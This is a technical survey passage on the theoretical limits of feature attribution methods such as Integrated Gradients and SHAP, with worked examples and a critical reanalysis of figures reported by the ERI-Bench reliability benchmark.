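Switching to another method or baseline can't fix every failure, because some desirable properties of attributions conflict. Several general theorems establish such conflicts or limits on what an attribution can reveal about a model. They mainly concern the stability, redundancy and training-trajectory axioms (A1 to A3), and each rests on assumptions that a user can sometimes avoid.

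### The same scores for models that behave in opposite ways

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can tell from an attribution how a model behaves near an input, such as whether a slightly higher x1 would raise or lower the output. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear in their sense if, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

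The three models below use only x1, and the input has x1 = 1.

| Model | Output for x1 below 0.8 | Output for x1 of 0.8 or more | Score of x1, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 | x1 | 1 |
| B | 1.5x1 | 2 − x1 | 1 |
| C | 12.25x1 − 9 | x1 | 10 |

Any complete and linear method gives x1 the whole difference between the outputs at 1 and at 0. Models A and B therefore get the same score, even though raising x1 raises A's output and lowers B's. Models A and C are identical for every x1 above 0.8 but get very different scores.

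In the general proof, we likewise choose any behaviour near the input, then adjust the model farther away, where the baseline or background lies, to give x1 any score we like. The other features score 0 because the model doesn't use them. Two models with opposite local behaviour can thus have identical attributions. A test based on the attribution then has the same probability p of returning "falling" for both models. It is right with probability p for the falling model and 1 − p for the rising one, which is no better than guessing "falling" at random with probability p.

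The theorem assumes continuous features, some background outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and a model class rich enough to contain the adjusted models, such as ReLU networks of reasonable size. Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP are complete and linear, and the argument also works for DeepLIFT, which gives 0 to a feature with no connection to the output. Conditional SHAP isn't linear in this sense when features are dependent, because it credits features the model ignores.

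The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores. Sarpong and Commey misread it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The theorem does not conflict with any of the four reliability axioms. It is most closely related to A3, because models A and C show that the scores can differ greatly between models that agree only near the input. Interventional SHAP still satisfies A3 under function closeness, which requires the models to agree everywhere.

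The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained models may be better behaved. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues average over the simple models ax^n − x, where a is a standard normal random number. For n = 2, the input 1 and a background of 0.8 and −0.8 in equal parts, the slope at the input is 2a − 1 and the score is 0.36a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31% of the time. The proposition states that this share is between 25% and 50% whenever the average of x^n over the background is between 1/2 and 1, but it omits a necessary condition, that the background average about 0. The single baseline 0.87 violates this condition, and the signs then differ only about 1% of the time.

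They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether the scores revealed which way to move a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not on images.

The part of this experiment about directions is weaker evidence than it looks. A high score was treated as a prediction that raising the feature would raise the output. But for the linear model 3x1 with a baseline at the average, 0, the score is 3 at x1 = 1 and −3 at x1 = −1, although the slope is 3 at both. Pooled over many inputs, such scores predict direction no better than chance, even for linear models. Dividing each score by the feature's value minus its baseline would fix this for linear models. The sign problem may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline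 was each feature's minimum, since no feature is then below its baseline. SHAP and Integrated Gradients also did poorly on a second test, which avoided the sign problem by using only the size of the scores to find features that the output was sensitive to.

One way around these limits is to put the baseline inside the neighbourhood of interest. With a baseline of 0.9, the score is 0.1 for model A and −0.1 for model B. Another is to give up completeness and use the gradient, which is correct for small enough changes. The most reliable is to skip the attribution and query the model directly. Suppose the output changes at most L times as much as the feature, and somewhere within a range of length δ it differs by at least ε from its present value. Then it differs from that value along a stretch at least ε/L long, and n random queries all miss this stretch with probability at most (1 − ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.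 With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, 11 queries find the change at least 91% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for ten features.

### Recourse against continuity

People who are refused a loan may want recourse, which means knowing what they could change to get the loan. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) say that an attribution provides recourse if the user can reach a good enough outcome by moving the features in its direction, no further than they can manage. The attribution's length doesn't matter. If no good enough outcome is within reach, any attribution is acceptable.

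"Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust" proves that, for some models, no attribution can both always provide recourse and be continuous. Suppose the model returns x², and the user can move x by up to 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. When x is above 0.25, the user has to increase x, so the attribution must be positive. When x is below −0.25, the user has to decrease x, so the attribution must be negative. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction to move in even though recourse is possible.

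1. Moving right by 1 changes the output by 2x + 1, which is enough if x is at least −0.25.
2. Moving left by 1 changes it by 1 − 2x, which is enough if x is at most 0.25.
3. Below −0.25 only moving left works, so the score must be negative. Above 0.25 it must be positive.
4. A continuous score has to pass through 0 somewhere in between. But a score of 0 points nowhere, and recourse is possible at every point in between.

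The same conflict arises for any reach and for any goal that depends only on the outputs before and after the move, except goals that are always or never met. For each such combination of reach and goal, there is a continuous model on which no attribution method can succeed. The theorem bears on A1, which requires more than continuity, and on the distributional-robustness axiom (A4), which jumps in the scores can also break. It concerns inputs near where the helpful direction switches, whereas the result of Bilodeau and colleagues applies at any input.

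Methods with continuous scores must therefore sometimes fail to provide recourse. For example, take SHAP on x² again, with a background on which x² averages 1. The score is x² − 1, which is 3 at x = −2. A positive score implies that increasing x would raise the output, but at x = −2 a small change raises the output only if it decreases x.

For Integrated Gradients, Fokkema and colleagues use the example exp(−x²), with a baseline of 0 and a user who wants to lower the output. The score is exp(−x²) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. At x = 1 it is −0.63, so it points left, towards higher outputs. Much of this failure comes from reading a contribution as a direction. Dividing the score by x gives the average slope from the baseline, and reversing the sign of that slope gives the right direction everywhere except at 0, where it vanishes. The failure at 0 is the one the theorem makes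 unavoidable. Fokkema and colleagues also call Integrated Gradients continuous in general, which is true for smooth models like this one but not for max(x1, x2).

A more realistic example is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness. The check squares the difference, as in the x² model, so the user can pass by making the background either lighter or darker. For one rejected picture, Integrated Gradients gave every pixel a score of 0 and SHAP gave every pixel the same barely visible negative score. Neither map helps the user, because the first suggests no change and the second suggests darkening the whole picture evenly, which doesn't change the contrast.

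Counterfactual explanations, which report the nearest input with an acceptable outcome, always provide recourse and so violate continuity instead. If a classifier accepts everything outside a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, the nearest accepted input is (1, 0) for a user at (0.01, 0) but (−1, 0) for a user at (−0.01, 0).

Fokkema and colleagues discuss several escapes:

- Report a set of directions instead of one. Between −0.25 and 0.25, the x² user would see both left and right. Even so, the second option appears suddenly at −0.25, so the set is continuous only in a weaker, one-sided sense.
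- Explain in terms of more abstract features. "Increase the contrast" is stable advice, although the user still has to decide whether to lighten or darken the background.
- Restrict the model. If the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points, each input has exactly one nearest accepted input, which changes continuously. Linear classifiers qualify, but few complex models do.

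They also show that, with one feature, a continuous attribution can provide recourse exactly when every user with a remedy can be assigned to move left or right so that the two groups don't touch. This condition can be easier to meet when users can move less. In the x² example, if users can move by only 0.5, nobody between −0.25 and 0.25 has a remedy, and the continuous score x provides recourse to everyone who has one.

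"Robust recourse" often refers instead to advice that still works after the developer updates the model, which is closer to A3. According to *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), low robustness requirements leave people many different options, while strict ones worsen disparities between groups.

### Completeness against scores that stay constant

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) ask that attribution scores depend only on the slopes and constant term of the region containing the input, so that they stay the same throughout that region. The gradient satisfies this property, called weak dependence on the input, but they prove that it is incompatible with completeness.

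Constant scores conflict with ordinary completeness. For example, the model 3x1 + x2 returns 4 at (1, 1) and 8 at (2, 2), so the same scores can't add up to both differences from a zero baseline. Srinivas and Fleuret use a broader definition, which requires only that the output can be recovered from the scores and the input together. Constant scores of 3 and 1 satisfy it for this model. Their proof for models with several regions is a counting argument. With D features, each region has D slopes and a constant, or D + 1 numbers in total, but an attribution has only D. The argument assumes that the scores vary continuously with the slopes and the constant, because otherwise a method could encode two numbers in the digits of one score.

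The example has slopes (1, 3) when both features are at most 1, and (3, 1) when both are above 1. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline behaves as follows in the second region.

| Input | Slopes | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

The ranking reverses although the slopes never change. Srinivas and Fleuret set the function to 0 elsewhere, which makes it discontinuous, but a small ReLU network can produce the same table by adding a function of x1 to a function of x2. For such a sum, every method that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy must give these scores, including baseline SHAP. Srinivas and Fleuret find the reversal counter-intuitive. It seems less so given that the scores describe the whole route from the baseline, and x2 mattered more on the first part of it.

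The result bears on A1 only indirectly. Weak dependence is stricter than A1 inside a region but allows jumps between regions, as with the gradient. Interventional SHAP is complete and satisfies A1 for any Lipschitz model, so completeness and A1 don't conflict.

Scoring the biases as well as the input features resolves this conflict. A ReLU network's output equals the gradient times the input plus the contribution of every bias. For ReLU(x − 1) at x = 3, the slope is 1 and the bias contributes −1, so the output is 1 × 3 − 1 = 2. The slope and the bias contribution are both constant wherever the unit is on, and together they determine the output for a given input. Networks without biases need no extra scores. But a real network can have a great many biases, and merging their contributions into a single heatmap brings the conflict back.

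### Conflicting demands on global importance

*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) proves two results about how different kinds of score should relate. The first concerns the reasonable requirement that a feature's global importance be the average of its local importances. This requirement conflicts with marginal contribution importance (MCI), a global score that credits a feature with the largest gain it brings to any set of other features.

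| Features present | Value in row 1 | Value in row 2 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

In row 1, adding x1 raises the value most when x2 is already present, from 1 to 2. In row 2, adding x1 raises it most when x1 is on its own, from 0 to 1. The local scores for x1 are both 1, so their average is 1, but its largest gain in the last column is only 0.5. For x2, the average local score is 1.5 and the largest gain in the last column is 1. The average of the maxima exceeds the maximum of the averages because the set that gives the largest gain can differ between rows. The published calculation contains an error, but the conclusion holds.

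MCI matters for the redundancy axiom (A2) because it gives two copies of a feature equal scores and keeps the remaining copy's score the same when the other is removed. Using MCI for these properties means giving up averaging. The Shapley value allows averaging because its formula is linear in the values, but the common practice of averaging the magnitudes of SHAP scores loses that linearity.

The second theorem concerns the seemingly natural requirement that a feature score the same for the data as for any model that predicts the outcome perfectly. Suppose a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches, and height fully determines the outcome. One perfect model uses only centimetres and another uses only inches, so the dummy axiom gives the unused feature a score of 0 in each model. The data's scores must match those of both models, so both features score 0 and height appears not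 to matter. *The Attribution Impossibility* also derives its ranking result from a conflict between two such models.

This theorem is relevant to A2 because it involves a duplicate column, and to A3 if two models count as close when they agree on the data. It covers any method with the dummy property, such as Integrated Gradients, interventional SHAP and permutation importance. Harel and colleagues present dummy as a property of SHAP in general, but conditional SHAP lacks it and avoids the limit by giving both columns equal credit. Mutual information also avoids the limit. A method can keep the dummy property if data and model scores are not required to agree, which makes sense if the two scores are meant to measure different things.

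### Replies and newer theorems

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are the problem. They show that when a model is nearly linear, completeness, linearity and dummy keep the scores close to the gradient times the distance from the baseline. If all d features lie between 0 and 1, the model's curvature never exceeds M, and the scores change at most L times as much as the model's outputs, then the difference between the scores and that product has length at most LdM/2.

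Baseline SHAP satisfies the last condition, A3 under function closeness with a fixed rate, for L = 2√d. For x1x2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the gradient times the input is (1, 1) and SHAP gives (1/2, 1/2). The difference has length 0.71, far below the theorem's bound of 2.83, so the theorem is not very informative for this model. Integrated Gradients fails the condition for every L, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but its formula directly gives a tighter bound, M√d/2, which here equals the length of the difference.

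Their alternative keeps linearity and drops completeness and dummy. They first choose scores for simple models that return 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then build other models out of these. In their opening example, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies uniformly from 0 to 1. If the model's output is just x1, x2 still gets a score of 0.5. This version also doesn't solve the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified. Two models that use only x1 can get the same scores even if one is rising at the input and the other is falling, because the scores depend only on the output at the input and the average output.

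In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be. They take all models in a class that make the observed prediction and keep only those with the same explanation. The remaining class must be less complex, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. A differentiable function can have any slope at the input and still fit any labels at other points.

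That standard is demanding because it covers the whole function. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a gradient still describes how the model responds to a sufficiently small change, even if it gives no information about the rest of the model. Günther and colleagues go further and doubt that current local methods could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, but that is a legal question that the theorem alone can't settle.

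*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) extends the argument beyond attributions to explanations of any type. It describes a trade-off in which, roughly, an AI that performs well in a complex environment can't have an explanation that is both completely faithful and simple enough to interpret. Attributions are not completely faithful to begin with, so the practical question is how much we can still learn from a few scores.

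Günther and colleagues show that extra guarantees can make explanations informative. For SHAP, it is enough to know that the model is a shallow tree, and for gradients, that the function has small slopes and curvature. Suppose a developer certifies that a model's second derivative never exceeds 2 in magnitude, and the slope for a feature is 3. Raising that feature by 0.1 must then raise the output by between 0.29 and 0.31. The developer could instead certify that the same explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input. This guarantee resembles A1, but it applies only to a particular model and input, and an auditor could check it.

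## What benchmark measurements show

Sengupta and colleagues built ERI-Bench, named after their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI), to measure how far a trained network's attribution scores move in ordinary use. Proofs can show whether a method's scores ever jump, but not how far they move in practice. Each test makes one small change, measures the distance between the attributions before and after, and averages these distances into a drift. The reliability score is 1/(1 + drift), so a drift of 0 gives a score of 1 and a drift of 1 gives 0.5.

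### The tests and the published figures

ERI-Bench has four main tests:

- Noise: add Gaussian noise to the input (A1).
- Duplication: turn one feature into a noisy copy of another (A2).
- Checkpoints: explain the same input at successive stages of training (A3).
- Time: compare the explanations of consecutive inputs in a sequence, which none of the four axioms covers.

The paper also defines a score for shifted data (A4), but its main results table has no column for it.

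Sengupta and colleagues used small fully connected networks for EEG recordings and for recognising activities such as walking from motion sensors. They used an LSTM, a network designed for sequences, for hourly electricity demand in five Norwegian zones, and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 images. They trained each model from 10 random starts and drew 500 random samples per test. They used a zero baseline for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, 100 background rows for DeepSHAP, and ten shuffles per feature for permutation importance.

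The table gives the published figures for EEG, activity recognition and electricity demand, in that order. The paper labels all of them as drifts, so lower should be better.

| Method | Noise | Duplication | Time | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.997, 0.997, 0.998 | 0.971, 0.996, 0.999 | 0.024, 0.003, 0.949 | 0.682, 0.323, 0.931 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.998, 0.994, 0.997 | 0.972, 0.997, 0.999 | 0.026, 0.014, 0.948 | 0.968, 0.782, 0.925 |
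| DeepSHAP | 0.949, 0.755, 0.977 | 0.914, 0.765, 0.977 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.875 | 0.841, −0.289, 0.559 |
| Permutation importance | 0.996, 0.995, 0.997 | 0.967, 0.998, 0.999 | 0.475, 0.418, 0.937 | 0.832, 0.833, 0.930 |
| Mutual information, HSIC | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | – |
| MCIR | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Random scores | 7.07, 32.56, 6.36 | 7.09, 31.79, 5.65 | 0.004, 0.002, 0.006 | 0.602, 0.431, 0.444 |

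### Most of the "drifts" are probably scores

Elsewhere in the paper, Sengupta and colleagues report many of the same numbers as reliability scores, where higher is better. The entries for Integrated Gradients show the conflict.

| Test | Published "drift" | Score if it really is a drift | Score quoted in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, EEG | 0.9968 | 0.50 | about 0.997 |
| Checkpoints, EEG | 0.6824 | 0.59 | about 0.68 |
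| Checkpoints, activity | 0.3227 | 0.76 | about 0.32 |
| Checkpoints, electricity | 0.9309 | 0.52 | about 0.93 |
| Time, EEG | 0.0236 | 0.977 | 0.9769 |

In the first four rows, the values labelled "drift" are scores, so higher is better. The 0.997 for Integrated Gradients under noise on EEG therefore means a drift of about 0.003, and its checkpoint result of 0.93 on electricity demand is good.

Sengupta and colleagues call redundancy a dominant failure mode of popular methods, but they report average duplication scores above 0.96 in an appendix and conclude there that explainers generally cope with mild redundancy. If the table's entries are scores, they support the appendix rather than the paper's main conclusion.

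The time column has the opposite problem, because its entries make more sense as cosine similarities than as drifts. If they were drifts, random scores would be steadier over time than Integrated Gradients on all three datasets. Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point in the same direction, and it averages about 0 for independent random vectors. Under this reading, consecutive EEG explanations from Integrated Gradients would be almost unrelated. The quoted 0.9769 comes from putting 0.0236 into 1/(1 + drift), a formula that would give random scores 0.996.

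The appendix describes the checkpoint score as the cosine similarity between average attributions at successive checkpoints. DeepSHAP's score of −0.289 on activity recognition could be a cosine similarity but not a drift, because a distance can't be negative. If it is a cosine similarity, DeepSHAP's average attributions pointed in partly opposite directions from one checkpoint to the next, which would be the worst checkpoint result in the table. Some of the paper's proofs use a different formula, 1 − drift, which can also be negative.

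The entries for mutual information and HSIC are normalised dependence scores, which a note to the table says are included for reference, rather than test results. Sengupta and colleagues also say that both measures are constant by definition and so perfectly reliable, although they had computed local versions that vary with the input. In a separate test on simulated causal data, mutual information scored 0.94 under noise and 0.87 across checkpoints, where a constant would have scored 1.

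The zeros for MCIR, the paper's ratio of unique to total information, hold by construction, as the paper acknowledges. These zeros don't show how MCIR behaves when recomputed after a change, and in the earlier noisy-copy example, making the copy slightly more accurate changed the scores a lot.

### What the duplication test detects

The main text defines duplication drift by comparing explanations before and after two features are merged. An appendix instead keeps the model fixed, replaces one feature's value with a near-copy of another's, and compares the attributions for the original and modified inputs.

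The appendix's version doesn't test redundancy. For the model 3x1 + x2 with a zero baseline, the Integrated Gradients scores at (1, −1) are (3, −1). Replacing x2 with a copy of x1 changes the input to (1, 1) and the scores to (3, 1). The drift is 2, even though the scores correctly reflect the new input. If the input is already (1, 1), the replacement changes nothing and the drift is 0, even though the copies have unequal scores of 3 and 1.

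For the four standard methods, the noise and duplication entries differ by less than 0.04 on every dataset, as expected if both tests simply disturb the input.

A more direct test duplicated one sensor channel in data resembling the activity recordings.

| Method | Original channel | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| SHAP | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mutual information | 0.55 | 0.53 |
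| HSIC | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Random scores | 0.51 | 0.50 |

For mutual information and HSIC, the copy gets about as much credit as the original, which agrees with the proofs. The near-equal scores for Integrated Gradients are less informative because they are averaged over several networks. The average can look equal even if each network gives more credit to one of the two features, and random scores also look equal on average.

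### Stable explanations can be useless

A second set of results separates stability from usefulness. In this set the drifts do match the scores, since a drift of 3.8741 gives a score of 1/(1 + 3.8741) = 0.2052. Usefulness is the R² of a linear model trained on the features that each explanation ranks highest. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

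| Explanation | Drift under noise | Drift over time | Time score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.1363 | 3.8741 | 0.2052 | 0.8686 |
| The same constant for every input | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.0002 |
| The average attribution for every input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2283 |
| Label only | – | 0.5870 | 0.6301 | 0.7283 |

The constant explanation is perfectly stable but has no predictive value, while gradient times input is unsteady over time but has the highest R². Sengupta and colleagues therefore recommend combining the reliability score with a check on usefulness. R² is an imperfect check because a high value can come from information about the outcome rather than about how the model works. The label-only explanation, which judging by its name uses nothing from the model, reaches 0.73.

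They also claim that methods with high reliability consistently give a higher R², but their electricity data seem to contradict this. On that data, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance differ by at most 0.012 on each of the four tests, but their R² values are 0.72 and 0.33.

### Independent tests

Kamath and colleagues found much lower agreement, about 40%, for Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits, partly because they measured the overlap between top-ranked pixels under attack. The overlap was similar on clothing images. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on the digits, 0.1 on the clothing images, and 8/255 on traffic signs and flowers.

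Overlap and distance can lead to opposite conclusions about the same change. If the scores of two features move from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51), the distance is only 0.014 and the ERI-Bench score is 0.986, but the top-ranked feature has changed, so the top-one overlap falls from 100% to 0%. Overlap is the measure to use when only the ranking matters, and distance is more suitable when the sizes of the scores are used.

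Kamath and colleagues also prove that replacing each pixel's score with the average over a small window never increases the distance between two maps. Any stability bound for the original map therefore holds for the smoothed one, but not the other way round. If a score of 1 moves from one pixel to its neighbour, the original map changes by 1.41, but the map smoothed over three-by-three windows changes by only 0.27. This tolerance is sensible when both pixels show the same object, but it would hide a real problem if they belonged to different objects.

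DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes a test for correlated features that Salih and colleagues introduced in 2022. The test removes the most important feature, retrains the model, recomputes the scores and compares the ranks of the remaining features. A large shift in ranks counts as a lack of robustness because it suggests that a redundant feature has taken the removed feature's place. In 2024, Salih and colleagues proposed the Modified Informative Position, which is meant to keep the ranking steadier across these steps.

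This test resembles the unchanged-survivor version of A2, applied to ranks. Suppose x2 is a copy of x1, all features have variance 1, and the model is 3x1 + x2 + 2x3. Mean absolute SHAP and permutation importance both rank x3 above x2. After x1 is removed, the retrained model is 4x2 + 2x3, and both methods rank x2 above x3. Mutual information with the output ranks x2 above x3 both times, so it passes. But SHAP and permutation importance described each model correctly, and their rankings changed because retraining changed the model. The test is therefore more informative about rankings meant to describe the data than about rankings meant to describe a particular model.

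Caraker and colleagues (2026) and *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy* (2026) report retraining results that are less reassuring than most of ERI-Bench's checkpoint scores. But both studies use ranks, and the models they compare can differ far more than two successive checkpoints do.

### Why averages can hide failures

The appendix describes averaging the attributions over inputs before comparing checkpoints, which can also hide large changes. Suppose half the inputs have scores (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), and an update swaps the scores of every input. The average stays at (0.5, 0.5), so the cosine similarity is 1 even though every explanation has reversed. The formal definition of the checkpoint score requires comparing each input's attributions across checkpoints before averaging, which would reveal the change.

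In the same appendix, Sengupta and colleagues use checkpoint scores to choose between versions of a model. They say that the most reliable checkpoint was also the most accurate for seven of ten seeds, but their table shows six. The ten listed scores average 0.897, not the published 0.908.

A method that fails the stability axiom can still look excellent when its stability is averaged over noise, even if the average is correct. For example, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives all the credit for max(x1, x2) to the larger feature, so its scores jump wherever x1 = x2. But if inputs are spread evenly over the square from (1, 1) to (2, 2), adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each feature rarely changes which one is larger, so the average change in the scores is small.

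1. The noise changes which feature is larger for about one input in 900.
2. Each such switch moves the attribution by about 2.1 on average, which contributes 0.0024 to the average drift.
3. The other inputs contribute about 0.0008, because the larger feature's score moves with the noise.

The total drift is 0.0032 and the reliability score is 0.997, matching the published figure for Integrated Gradients on EEG. A method can therefore get this score even with jumps of any steepness. Such jumps are also possible with the score of 0.992 on CIFAR-10, where the median change was 0.002.

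Exact interventional SHAP has a stronger guarantee under input changes than Integrated Gradients, but DeepSHAP had the lowest noise score of the four standard methods on all three datasets. DeepSHAP only approximates exact SHAP, and its background sample can add noise. For the model 3x1 + x2 with features of variance 1, input noise of 0.01 changes the attribution of x1 by about 0.03, while a background of 100 rows gives that attribution a standard error of 0.3. If the software draws new rows for each explanation, most of the measured change in the attribution comes from the background.

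In a separate image test, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.87 under noise and 0.77 across checkpoints, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.94 and 0.89. These averages can't show whether the Grad-CAM++ heatmaps had discontinuities or just changed steeply.

Averages can hide rare jumps. In the max(x1, x2) example, the median change is about 0.0007 and the largest is about 2.8. Even the 99th percentile would not reveal the jumps, because they affect only about 0.1% of inputs. A search that moves inputs towards x1 = x2 would find them quickly, much as the image attacks search for damaging perturbations.
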